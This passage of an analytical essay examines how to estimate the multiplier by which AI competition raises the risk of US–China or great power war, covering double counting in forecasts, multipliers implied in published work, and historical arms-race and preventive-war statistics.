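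Share prices don't give a usable baseline because they reflect too many other things, including demand for AI chips, and people interpret them in opposite ways. The American diplomat Michael DeSombre, quoted in Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026), said that investors overestimate the chance of a conflict across the strait by 2027, though as an official he has reasons to sound reassuring. A few years earlier, a trader commenting on Manifold argued that investors saw little risk, because TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, still traded at about the same multiple of its earnings as in 2020. Another trader replied that TSMC's shares should have risen much more, as the rest of the chip industry's had.

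### Double counting

Anyone forecasting in 2025 or 2026 whether the US and China would go to war knew that the two countries were competing over AI. In November 2025, the page for MetaculusOutlooks and TomL's question linked to a Fox News report on China's "advanced AI warfare systems". If forecasters thought this competition made war more likely, their 15% already includes that effect, and applying an AI multiplier to the full 15% would count it twice.

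Suppose the forecasters' 15% chance of war over nine years already includes an AI multiplier of 1.5 on the yearly rate. The 15% implies a yearly rate of about 1.8%. Dividing this by 1.5 gives 1.2%, or about a 10% chance of war over nine years without the effect of AI. Multiplying this 10% baseline by 1.5 returns roughly the original 15%. An analyst who instead multiplies the 15% by 1.5 gets 22.5%, which applies the AI multiplier twice, for a total of 2.25.

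Dividing the probability itself by 1.5 also gives 10% here, but this shortcut is inaccurate for large probabilities. For the 49% forecast of at least 100 deaths, it gives 33%, while dividing the yearly rate gives 36%.

If the analyst agrees with the forecasters about AI, 15% is already the right answer and there is nothing left to multiply. If the analyst thinks the multiplier should be 2 and the forecasters used 1.5, the yearly rate should rise by 2 divided by 1.5, or about 1.33. In general, if *F* is the forecast, *k* the multiplier it already contains and *m* the analyst's own multiplier, the adjusted probability is

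1 − (1 − *F*)^(*m*/*k*)

Setting *m* to 1 gives the AI-free baseline. The table applies the formula to the 15% forecast.

| Multiplier already in the forecast | AI-free baseline | Result if the analyst's multiplier is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 28% |
| 1.2 | 13% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% |

In the last row, the analyst expects AI to matter less than the forecasters expect it to, so the correct adjustment lowers the forecast. An analyst who assumes that forecasters have ignored AI is using the first row, usually without saying so.

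### How much AI effect a forecast contains

Nobody can observe the AI multiplier already built into a forecast. Each forecaster gives one probability, and there is no comparison group that follows US–China relations closely but has never heard of AI. Asking forecasters would help only a little, since most probably never worked out a separate figure for AI. A pooled forecast also mixes estimates from people who think AI matters a great deal with estimates from people who gave it no thought.

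Older forecasts offer partial evidence of AI's effect, because forecasters worried less about the AI race a few years ago. The yearly rate implied by the 2035 forecast rose slightly between June 2023 and November 2025. If AI caused all of that rise, it multiplied the rate by about 1.1. But starting from December 2024 gives a multiplier of 1.9, so the result depends mostly on the starting date. AI competition was also already under way in June 2023. ChatGPT was public, and the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips the previous October. Older forecasts can therefore show at most how much forecasters have since raised their estimates because of AI.

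Comparing the US–China forecasts with those for another pair of countries can remove some changes that affected everyone. 80,000 Hours gave a pooled forecast of 19% in June 2023 for a war between China and India before 2035. By November 2025 the figure was 12%, according to the Metaculus page for a question by havlickova.blanka (2021). The yearly China–India rate fell from about 1.8% to 1.4% while the US–China rate rose slightly, so the US–China rate grew by a factor of about 1.4 relative to the China–India rate. AI might explain this, since it matters much more to the American rivalry with China than to India's, but calmer relations on the China–India border or the dispute over tariffs might equally explain it. The factor of 1.4 is therefore best read as a rough, upper-end guess at how much AI raised the risk over those two and a half years.

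Forecasters' written reasons are more direct evidence, although few people leave them. One commenter on Manifold stressed Xi Jinping's age, then 70, and his wish to be remembered for absorbing Taiwan. Another argued that cheap naval drones of the kind Ukraine has used could sink an invasion fleet. A third described the Chinese leadership as too cautious to attempt an invasion with a 40% chance of success. None of them gave competition over AI as a reason for war, which suggests that it had little influence on the price at the time. But these are only a few comments from several years ago, and the traders who moved the price most may not have commented. Comments from 2026 would be more useful, as would forecasting questions explicitly about AI.

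Overall, this evidence suggests that the Metaculus forecast already includes a fairly small AI multiplier, perhaps between 1 and 1.5. Dividing the forecast by that multiplier would give an AI-free baseline of 10% to 15% over nine years. Doing the same with the lower Metaculus answers of 5% and 6% gives about 3% to 6%.

### A Taiwan war before AGI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives another reason to think that much of the forecast risk has little to do with AI. The post argues that most AI forecasters wrongly assume that any war over Taiwan would be largely about AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, the Chinese leadership considers an invasion or blockade only because the United States has more computing power. According to the post, a war could easily start before either government is "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously.

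China has motives for war with the US that have nothing to do with AI. It is building special invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries, and some observers say its army hopes to be ready by 2027, its centenary. China's leaders may also see the next few years as their best chance before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. When many forecasters expected AI to take off around 2027, there seemed to be little time for any of this to cause a war first. Some forecasters behind *AI 2027* have since moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s, which leaves more time.

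The post's author bet against Manifold's 22% probability of an invasion by the end of 2027, and doesn't claim that war is likely. The post advises readers to give its argument less weight if they are confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030. The officials quoted by The Straits Times also weaken the argument, because if an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, any war over Taiwan would probably start later, when leaders have had more time to take AGI seriously.

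AI competition can also affect the risk of war before anyone in government believes in AGI. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Taiwan makes many of the chips both countries depend on. A government can care a great deal about those chips for ordinary economic and military reasons. The post is persuasive that a Taiwan war could start for reasons other than AI, but less persuasive that AI would have no influence on the decision to fight.

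If the argument is right, forecasts driven mainly by Taiwan include less of AI's effect than they appear to, so the correction for double counting should be small. The analyst's own multiplier should also apply only to the years in which AI could plausibly affect the decision to fight. If the AI-free baseline is 10% over nine years, doubling the yearly rate throughout gives a 19% chance of war. If the rate doubles only after four years, when leaders start to take AGI seriously, the chance is 15%. Adding a multiplier of 1.2 for the first four years, to account for competition over chips, raises it to 16%.

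A war over Taiwan would in turn change the AI race. The post predicts that it would slow AI progress by cutting off Taiwanese chips, and cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also warns that leaders might start taking AGI seriously during the war and attack chip factories and data centres. AI could then make the war much worse even though it had no part in starting it. An analyst would therefore need to include this effect when estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange, but not when estimating the chance of war.

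## Multipliers in print, stated and implied

Published work on AI and war gives many reasons to raise a baseline estimate but very few numbers for how much to raise it. Most authors argue only that AI makes war more likely, which is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size. For example, if AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, the multiplier is probably above 1, but it could as easily be 1.05 as 5. A multiplier of 1.05 applied to the yearly rate behind a 10% baseline gives 10.5%, while a multiplier of 5 gives 41%.

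Measuring the size of a risk multiplier requires comparing how often wars start with and without the factor. Nobody has that comparison for advanced AI, so any multiplier for it must come from a historical analogy, forecasters or a guess.

### Arguments that give only a direction

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt comes close to stating a multiplier. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* is about a "takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific research and technology advances much faster than it does now. Before considering any mechanism, Cotton-Barratt suggests, one might think a takeoff equally likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold or to raise it tenfold. Even that would be alarming, because the current risk seems fairly low. If it is 0.1% a year, a tenfold fall removes only 0.09 percentage points, while a tenfold rise adds 0.9. (The average of the two multipliers is about 5, although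 neither direction is favoured.)

Cotton-Barratt then goes through the causes of war that James Fearon lists, adds a few others, and concludes that the risk will rise. The reasons include the familiar dangers of preventive war and misjudged strength, and the fact that leaders would have no similar experience to guide them. AI could help prevent war, for instance by inspecting weapons or negotiating agreements, but Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to arrive before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to use.

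These reasons shift weight from the tenfold fall to the tenfold rise, but Cotton-Barratt doesn't say how much, and the tenfold figures were only illustrations. The claim about timing is more useful to an analyst. If the dangers come before the remedies, the multiplier should be highest during the takeoff and lower afterwards, so a constant multiplier for the period to 2050 would fit poorly. Cotton-Barratt also sets aside nuclear wars that misaligned AI systems start deliberately, so even a precise version of this multiplier would leave out part of AI's effect.

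*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a baseline but no multiplier. The baseline is Luisa Rodriguez's 2019 estimate of a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with an 11% chance that an exchange causes a severe nuclear winter. According to the essay, AGI under human control would probably increase these estimates "considerably", a claim it supports only by citing two other works.

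A risk of 0.38% a year comes to 3.7% over ten years. "Considerably" could mean a multiplier of 1.3, which gives 4.8%, or 3, which gives 11%. It is also unclear which estimate the word applies to. If AGI multiplied both the chance of an exchange and the chance that an exchange causes nuclear winter by 1.5, the yearly risk of nuclear winter would rise by a factor of 2.25.

The entrants gave numbers elsewhere, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI that humans still control at 6.0%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. They gave no number here, probably because they lacked evidence. In reply to a critical comment, they conceded that they should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of depending so much on published literature. They also define rapid, unintended escalation by automated military systems as a loss of control, so "considerably" doesn't cover one of the main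 ways AI might start a war.

Newer work is no more numerical. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that building superintelligence would create "a significant risk of great power conflict" unless one of three conditions held, and argues that China would probably notice the United States getting close. Rendall and colleagues describe more mechanisms, including some that favour peace, such as AI helping countries to make binding commitments, but they don't combine them into an estimate. A longer list of mechanisms can make an analyst more confident that the multiplier is above 1, but it gives little indication of how far above. Ten mechanisms that each raise the risk by 1% would together raise it by about 10%, much less than a single mechanism that raises it by 50%.

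### Recovering a multiplier from a share of the risk

Some estimates imply a multiplier without stating it. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024), the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years at around 15%, "mostly" because of extreme tensions during an AI takeoff. Jurkovic gives no separate baseline, but these two statements limit what the baseline and the multiplier could be.

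At a steady rate, 15% over ten years is about 1.6% a year. If "mostly" means that AI accounts for more than half of that rate, the baseline is below 0.8% a year, or 7.8% over ten years. The full rate is therefore more than twice the baseline, which means that the implied multiplier exceeds 2. In general, if AI accounts for a share *s* of the yearly rate, the baseline is the remaining 1 − *s* of it, and

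multiplier = 1 / (1 − *s*)

The table applies this to the 15% forecast.

| Share of the yearly rate due to AI | Implied multiplier | Ten-year baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 12% |
| 50% | 2 | 7.8% |
| 75% | 4 | 4.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6% |

"Mostly" implies a multiplier of at least 2 but no maximum, because people use the word for anything from 51% to 90% or more. A baseline from another source can narrow the range. Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38% a year would make the multiplier 4.3, but it covers only war between the United States and Russia. The baseline for nuclear war between any countries should be higher, and the multiplier therefore lower. On these assumptions, Jurkovic's multiplier is between 2 and about 4. The upper limit is only as reliable as Rodriguez's estimate, which dates from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

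Jurkovic's 15% already includes the recovered multiplier, so multiplying it by 2 would count AI's effect twice. An analyst could apply the multiplier to a different baseline, but the baseline and the forecast would have to cover the same event, and a forecast of nuclear war between any countries doesn't match a US–China baseline. Suppose the risk of nuclear war without AI is 0.8% a year, of which a US–China war accounts for 0.2 percentage points, and AI adds another 0.8 points, all through US–China rivalry. AI then multiplies the overall risk of nuclear war by 2 but the risk of a US–China nuclear war by 5. If the added risk is concentrated in this way, a multiplier recovered from a worldwide forecast is too low for a US–China war.

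The added risk may also be concentrated in time. If AI doubles the ten-year total but all the added risk falls in two years of takeoff, the multiplier is 6 in those two years and 1 in the other eight, so the forecast should depend on when the takeoff happens. Jurkovic's median date for AGI was 2027 in the original post and the end of 2029 by February 2026. A note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in November 2026 changed it to around the end of 2027. The notes recording these changes include no new figure for nuclear war.

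Jurkovic expects dangerous tensions by analogy with the Cold War. Shifts in the strategic balance led to some of its nuclear close calls, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Jurkovic thinks superintelligence would make those events seem trivial. This is a reasonable argument for a multiplier above 1. But the Cold War produced close calls and no nuclear war, so we can't infer from it how many more wars a larger shift would cause. The multiplier of at least 2 is Jurkovic's judgement, and the analogy is equally consistent with 1.2.

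### Recovering a multiplier from two estimates

A revised forecast can also imply a multiplier if AI was the reason for the revision. The 80,000 Hours profile on great power war looks like a good test because a later version gives AI a larger role. In the 2023 summary, Clare put the chance of a new great power war in roughly the next 30 years at about one in three and did not mention AI among the reasons. The current summary, from 2025 or later, still gives about one in three, although it adds that AI could upset the balance of power in ways that raise the risk. The profile also calls AI's accelerating development a major risk factor for such a war.

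The same probability over a shorter period implies a slightly higher yearly rate. If the older estimate covers 2023 to 2050 and the newer one 2025 to 2050, the rate rose from 1.5% to 1.6%, a multiplier of about 1.1. But Clare also gave a range of 30–40% in 2023, and a footnote in the current profile gives about 30%. Using the middle of that range and the footnote's figure gives a multiplier of 0.9. Both results are within rounding error of 1, so adding AI to the argument didn't meaningfully change the estimate.

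Probably nobody has recalculated the estimate, since the forecasts quoted beside it still date from 2023. It is also possible that Clare allowed for AI in 2023 without saying so, or thinks its effect is small. A multiplier of 1.5 on the yearly rate would have raised the estimate from one in three to about 46%, a noticeable change but still within the profile's broad range of 10% to 50%. 80,000 Hours has, however, raised the priority it gives the problem. In 2023 Clare described great power war as less pressing than the organisation's highest priorities, and the profile now puts it among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI. AI may have made such a war seem more important without making it seem more likely, for example by making it more destructive.

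A multiplier can also be inferred by comparing two forecasts, one about the world in general and one about the years around AGI. On Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, about 3,300 forecasters gave a 22% chance, or roughly 1.0% a year over 24 years. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, 37 people gave an early forecast of 10%. By late 2025 the forecast was 8%, from 60 people, according to the page for a related question by will_aldred (2024). If the 8% covers only the five years after AGI, it implies about 1.7% a year and a multiplier of 1.6. On the same assumption, the earlier 10% implies a multiplier of 2.

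However, the question's wording suggests that a war before AGI would also count. In that case, if AGI arrives in 2030, the window is about ten years long and the multiplier falls to 0.8. The 2050 question is also a poor baseline, because its page lists "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) as a factor that makes a world war more likely. The 22% is therefore not a forecast for a world without AGI, and the ratio probably understates the effect the forecasters had in mind. These forecasts are not a usable source for a multiplier, because whether it is above or below 1 depends on how one reads the question.

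### A multiplier in a formal model

The most careful published treatment is about a related multiplier. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) build two models to examine whether smaller wars, such as civil wars and proxy wars, make great power war more likely as AI advances.

Model A follows a single smaller war as it grows:

risk of great power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance that this creates pressure to escalate × (1 − chance that de-escalation succeeds)

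Suppose five smaller wars begin each year, great powers take opposing sides in 10% of them, 10% of those create serious pressure to escalate, and de-escalation succeeds 95% of the time. The risk is 0.25% a year. If AI-generated disinformation lowers the success rate of de-escalation from 95% to 90%, the failure rate doubles and so does the risk, to 0.5%. If AI also makes involvement and escalation each 1.2 times as likely, the risk reaches 0.72%, almost three times the original. Modest changes at several stages can therefore produce a large multiplier. (These numbers are only an illustration, as the paper doesn't fill in the model.)

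In Model B, smaller wars raise the general level of danger between great powers without directly growing into a great power war:

risk of great power war = instability effect × baseline rate of great power crises × chance that a crisis becomes war

The instability effect is a multiplier on the annual chance of great power war. At 1.0, smaller wars don't change that chance, and above 1.0 they raise it. If there is one great power crisis every five years and each has a 5% chance of becoming war, the baseline is 1% a year. An instability effect of 1.5 raises it to 1.5%.

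The instability effect includes the effect smaller wars would have without AI, so the AI multiplier is only the change in that effect as AI advances. If the instability effect would be 1.2 without advanced AI and 1.5 with it, the AI multiplier is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or 1.25. Kempkey and colleagues suggest taking the crisis rate from historical studies, but that rate already includes the usual effect of smaller wars, so multiplying it by the full instability effect would count that usual effect twice. The multiplier should cover only what has changed since, such as the rise in state-based conflicts to 61 in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

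Kempkey and colleagues judge it "likely" that the instability effect will rise through shifting alliances and disinformation as AI advances, and "somewhat likely" that it will rise through the testing of AI weapons in smaller wars. They take these terms from a British intelligence scale that assigns each term a range of probabilities, and they warn readers not to treat them as estimates of the effect's size. A 70% chance that the instability effect is above 1.0 is compatible with an effect of 1.01 or 10. The scale was designed for events that either happen or don't, while a multiplier can take any value.

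There are also good reasons not to estimate the size of the effect. In the weapons-testing pathway, the evidence that AI weapons are spreading is strong. Ukraine's Avengers system, which uses machine vision to search drone footage, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and lessons from the war are spreading among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Whether this makes a great power war more likely is much less certain. It depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers, and cheap drones in Ukraine have arguably favoured defenders.

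Another difficulty is that the spread of AI capabilities contributes to several of the pathways in the paper, and the pathways may also reinforce one another. If an analyst gave three pathways a multiplier of 1.3 each, multiplying them would give a total of about 2.2. The right total might be closer to 1.3 if all three multipliers mostly reflected the same trend, or it could be more than 2.2 if the pathways reinforced one another. The paper's models include neither effect, and the paper doesn't indicate which is larger.

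The historical record doesn't show how large the multiplier should be either. In Kempkey and colleagues' account, dozens of Cold War proxy wars never led to direct war between the superpowers. They argue that the danger was high but governments managed it well, and cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. That is plausible, but the absence of direct war would also fit a low chance of escalation combined with ordinary crisis management. AI would matter much more if the danger was high, because peace would then have depended on de-escalation that AI might weaken.

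The paper counts Korea as a close call that stopped short of great power war, but it was a smaller war that drew the United States and China into fighting each other. This gives Model A one clear precedent for the pair, though not one between two nuclear powers. A single case shows that the pathway is real, but it is far too little evidence to estimate how much more likely AI would make it.

### Whether to publish a guess

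If the evidence indicates only whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war, an analyst can publish a guess at the multiplier or give no number, as Kempkey and colleagues do. Giving no number is reasonable in a paper about which pathways matter. It is harder to defend when the analyst needs a final probability, because omitting the multiplier has the same effect as setting it to 1.

The best argument for publishing an explicit estimate, even a guess, is that other people can criticise it. If Clare had written that the chance of war was 25% without AI and 33% with it, readers could have asked why AI added eight points and not two or twenty. With only "one in three", they can't tell whether the estimate includes AI at all. Jurkovic's "mostly" is better, since readers can work out that it implies at least a doubling of the risk, and object that this seems too much or too little. Cotton-Barratt's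 range is more useful in one respect, because it shows that AI could greatly reduce the risk, which a single multiplier of 2 would not.

Criticism can correct a guess only if there is evidence to test it against, and for AI multipliers there is very little. Suppose one analyst uses a 10% baseline over nine years with a multiplier of 1, and another applies a multiplier of 1.5 to the yearly rate. The first gives peace a 90% chance and the second about 85%. Nine peaceful years would favour the first analyst by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1, which would hardly help to choose between them. Critics would have to challenge the analysts' reasons instead, but reasons that show only whether AI raises or lowers the risk fit a critic's alternative multiplier as well as they fit the analyst's.

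Readers can also give a published guess more authority than its author intended. Someone who quotes "a tenfold increase" from Cotton-Barratt without the equally likely tenfold decrease presents an expression of ignorance as a forecast. An analyst who publishes a multiplier should therefore label it as a judgement and state its range alongside.

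## Multipliers from past arms races and power shifts

Researchers have compared how often disputes become wars with and without an arms race. An analyst who thinks AI competition resembles an arms race can use the ratio of the two rates as a multiplier.

The best-known ratio comes from Wallace (1979), *Arms Races and Escalation*, which examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%). The risk ratio is just over 19, which would make even a small baseline probability of war alarming. Later counts give ratios closer to 2 or 3, but even those measure something different from what a US–China estimate needs.

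### Conditions for borrowing a ratio

A borrowed ratio has to measure the same outcome as the baseline. Wallace's ratio applies to the chance that an existing dispute becomes a war. A baseline for US–China war is the chance that a war starts, which also depends on how often disputes begin.

If an arms race makes each dispute three times as likely to become a war, the rate of war triples as long as the number of disputes stays the same. The rate rises by a factor of only 1.5 if the race also deters half of the disputes, and by a factor of 4.5 if it provokes 50% more. An analyst who knows only how much the race raises the chance that a dispute escalates can't tell which of these factors applies.

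Calculating the ratio also requires separating the effect of the arms race from the effect of the rivalry behind it. States build up their forces because they are already hostile, and hostile states fight more often anyway. In a hypothetical record of 260 disputes, arms races have no effect on whether war follows. Bitter rivals account for 60 of the disputes, of which 30% become wars, and other states account for 200, of which 5% do. Arms races come before 40 of the bitter rivals' disputes but only 20 of the others.

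| | Disputes after an arms race | Wars | Disputes without one | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals | 40 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Other states | 20 | 1 | 180 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 13 | 200 | 15 |

In total, 22% of disputes that follow an arms race become wars, compared with 7.5% of other disputes. Hostility alone produces this risk ratio of 2.9.

Finally, the baseline must not already come from rivals in an arms race or a power transition. The ratio compares disputes after an arms race with disputes without one, so it should only multiply a baseline for disputes without one. This rules out Allison's 75% for power transitions and any recent forecast for the United States and China. Even an average over all disputes includes some of the effect. In Wallace's data, 26% of all disputes became wars, so the 82% for disputes after an arms race is only 3.1 times the average. Multiplying the average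 by 20 would give a probability of more than 500%.

### How the ratio fell from 20 to about 3

Wallace measured arms races by fitting curves to each major power's military spending and combining the two sides' growth rates into an index. Critics couldn't replicate the index, which Wallace never published in full. They also pointed out that a fast enough buildup by one side could push the index over the threshold even if the other side was hardly arming, which most people wouldn't call an arms race.

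The choice of cases mattered even more. Wallace split each world war into separate disputes between pairs of countries, so a single war could supply many of the 23 escalations. One case was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the Second World War had been under way for years. The ratio also depends on only three wars among the 71 disputes without an arms race, and three more would have halved it.

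Diehl's reply to Wallace, *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), redid the test using a new index and disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970. Of the 13 disputes that came after an arms race, 3 became wars (23%), compared with 9 of the 73 without one (12%). The rate was 1.9 times as high after an arms race, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The debate then stalled because researchers kept changing the index and the list of disputes at the same time. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried different combinations of index and list and found a positive, significant link in all of them. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. With Diehl's index and a larger set of 257 disputes between major powers, the ratio was 3.2.

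The table compares the three counts. The 95% intervals show roughly which ratios fit each count, treating every dispute as independent.

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Ratio | 95% interval | Ratio to the average dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 | 3 of 71 | 19 | 6 to 60 | 3.1 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 | 9 of 73 | 1.9 | 0.6 to 6 | 1.7 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 | 17 of 204 | 3.2 | 1.7 to 6 | 2.2 |

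Diehl's result is compatible with Sample's multiplier of 3.2, though it is often read as evidence that arms races don't matter. Only 13 of Diehl's disputes followed an arms race, so the count fits anything from a moderate reduction in risk to a sixfold increase. A multiplier of 20 is much harder to reconcile with that count.

The ratio also depends on how soon after a dispute a war must start to be counted. Sample found that many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had both coded as arms races without war were between countries that went to war within five years. Recoding two of Diehl's ten arms races without war as ending in war would raise the ratio from 1.9 to 3.1, provided that no disputes without an arms race were recoded too.

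### Rivalry and deterrence

All three counts begin with disputes, so they are a poor test of deterrence. They would miss any case where an arms race frightened two countries into avoiding a dispute altogether. To avoid this problem, *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races separately from disputes. It studied "strategic rivals", pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. It again found no sign of deterrence when using a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps.

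This is better evidence for a multiplier above 1 than the earlier counts, because it covers the start of disputes as well as their escalation. Gibler and colleagues also found that only 13 of the 79 wars in the period they studied followed an arms race. If an arms race multiplies the risk by about 3, then arms races caused roughly 11% of those wars. A baseline from the general record of war therefore includes little of the effect of arms races and needs only a small correction for it.

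Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes some of the effect of hostility, but not all, because some rivals are much more hostile than others. In newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, 20 of the 95 that followed a mutual military buildup became wars (21%), compared with 180 of the other 2,229 (8%), a ratio of 2.6. However, the coding of buildups is provisional, and the data count each pair of countries at war as a separate war. The Correlates of War project lists only 95 wars between states, so many of the 200 pairs must come from the same few wars, as in Wallace's data.

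Researchers still disagree about how much of the link between arms races and war is due to rivalry. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking whether arms races themselves make leaders choose war (a direct link), cause something else that leads to war, such as more disputes (an indirect link), or occur alongside war because hostility causes both (a spurious link). Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found that arms races raise the risk of war in "locked-in" rivalries, those with a long history of disputes, so an average over all pairs of states may not describe any particular pair well. Sample (2012) tried three measures of rivalry and found that buildups had a substantial effect among rivals and non-rivals alike.

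If Rider and colleagues are right, an arms race may matter for a pair like the United States and China, which have a long history of disputes. That history should also raise the pair's baseline risk of war, so an analyst who raises the baseline for the rivalry and then applies a ratio that doesn't control for it counts the rivalry twice.

The multiplier also depends on the period. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the test to disputes involving minor states. Mutual buildups made escalation more likely between two major states and between two minor ones, but not in mixed disputes. After the Second World War, however, there was no pattern of escalation among major states, the group that includes the United States and China. This suggests a multiplier close to 1, but the evidence is weak because major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that a test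 could easily miss a real effect. Still, an analyst who takes a ratio of 3 from the full period since 1816 is relying mostly on wars from before nuclear weapons.

Recent work on military spending gives even less reason to expect a large multiplier. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. The absence of a link is informative because countries often arm when they expect a fight, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. In pairs of countries, the effect of spending on direct conflict between the two was not statistically significant. When the paper included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies, an 11% rise in the pair's joint spending was associated with a 5.3% fall in the probability of conflict ten years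 later.

At that rate, doubling the pair's joint spending would imply a multiplier of about 0.7, though a doubling is far outside the usual range of the data. The study also doesn't test arms races directly, since joint spending can rise when only one country is arming. It counts any conflict with at least 25 deaths a year, and with 61 conflicts in the sample of pairs, the results can't rule out a moderate rise in the risk of a large war. A 12% increase in spending reduced the long-run risk of conflict by 3.6% in democracies but raised it by 0.84% in autocracies, so the American and Chinese buildups may have opposite effects.

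### Expected shifts in power

AI could also lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it fears a rival's future strength, even if neither country is building up conventional forces. This fear is hard to study because researchers can observe a country's current power but not how powerful its rivals expect it to become. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) estimates these expectations with a statistical model. It finds that a state becomes more likely to start a war against another state when the other's expected future chance of winning rises.

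The power-shift estimate is closer to what an AI multiplier needs than the arms race studies are, because it measures how fear of a stronger rival affects the start of wars. But it gives the change in the rate of war for a given shift in power, so an analyst still has to estimate how large a shift AI will cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each ten-percentage-point rise in a rival's expected chance of winning multiplied the rate of war by 1.2. A thirty-point rise would then give a multiplier of 1.2³, or about 1.7. If AI caused a much larger shift than those in the historical data, the analyst would also have to assume that the same relationship holds.

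*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. A certain four-point gain in power and a 10% chance of a forty-point gain have the same average, but only the second resembles an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly. An analyst who assumes that the risk of war rises linearly with the average shift could therefore set the multiplier too low.

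In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that the danger also depends on what each side can see. (This is Nuno Monteiro, not the João Monteiro of the study on military spending.) They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state chooses, rather than from economic growth. In their model, a state decides whether to invest in new military power, and the investment takes time to pay off. The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, calls this delay the key innovation because it gives the rival time to attack. If the rival can see the investment, it would attack before the investment paid off, so the state doesn't invest and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may try to present its new strength as a fait accompli, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone.

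According to *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, posted on Monteiro's website, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming. The threat of an effective attack deters most states that would otherwise arm, so a larger share of the states under suspicion are innocent. The debate with Lake is about one such case, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

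This argument doesn't produce a multiplier and gives a reason to doubt that a single one exists. Suppose a government will attack once it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival has a hidden programme. Raising its suspicion from 10% to 30% then leaves the risk of war unchanged, while raising it from 35% to 45% starts a war. An average ratio from past examples would be wrong in both cases.

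AI could fit either version of the model. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already penetrated its networks. But large data centres are hard to hide, and companies advertise their best results. Visibility alone wouldn't guarantee peace. In the model, the threat of a preventive war keeps the peace by deterring investment that rivals can see. A preventive war against a nuclear power would be so damaging that both governments might dismiss the threat, though the expected damage is also a good reason not to attack.

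### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A hidden AI project also resembles a secret nuclear weapons programme, and governments have bombed several of those. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when they felt highly threatened by the prospect of the other country getting the bomb. The discussion paper version adds that neither fear of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred them.

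One coefficient in the Fuhrmann and Kreps study measures how much past violence between two countries raises the chance of an attack. According to a summary of the study, it is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, in a regression that Fox and colleagues reproduced in 2020. Read as a logistic coefficient, it corresponds to an odds ratio of about 17, close to Wallace's risk ratio, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 120. The analogy with AI requires an estimate of how much a weapons programme raises the chance of war. The coefficient doesn't measure that, because every target in the study had nuclear facilities.

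The outcome doesn't match either, because it includes plans that leaders discussed and dropped, as well as single air raids such as Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which caused far fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. Some attacks took place during wars that had already begun. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons were targeted, and calls such attacks relatively rare.

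None of those targets could retaliate with a nuclear weapon, while both the United States and China can. The finding that fear of retaliation doesn't deter attacks is therefore a poor guide to whether either would bomb the other's data centres. Governments have sometimes used force to stop a technology they feared, and an analyst could reasonably treat that as a possible pathway to war, but these cases don't provide a number by which to multiply a baseline.

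### Whether AI competition is an arms race

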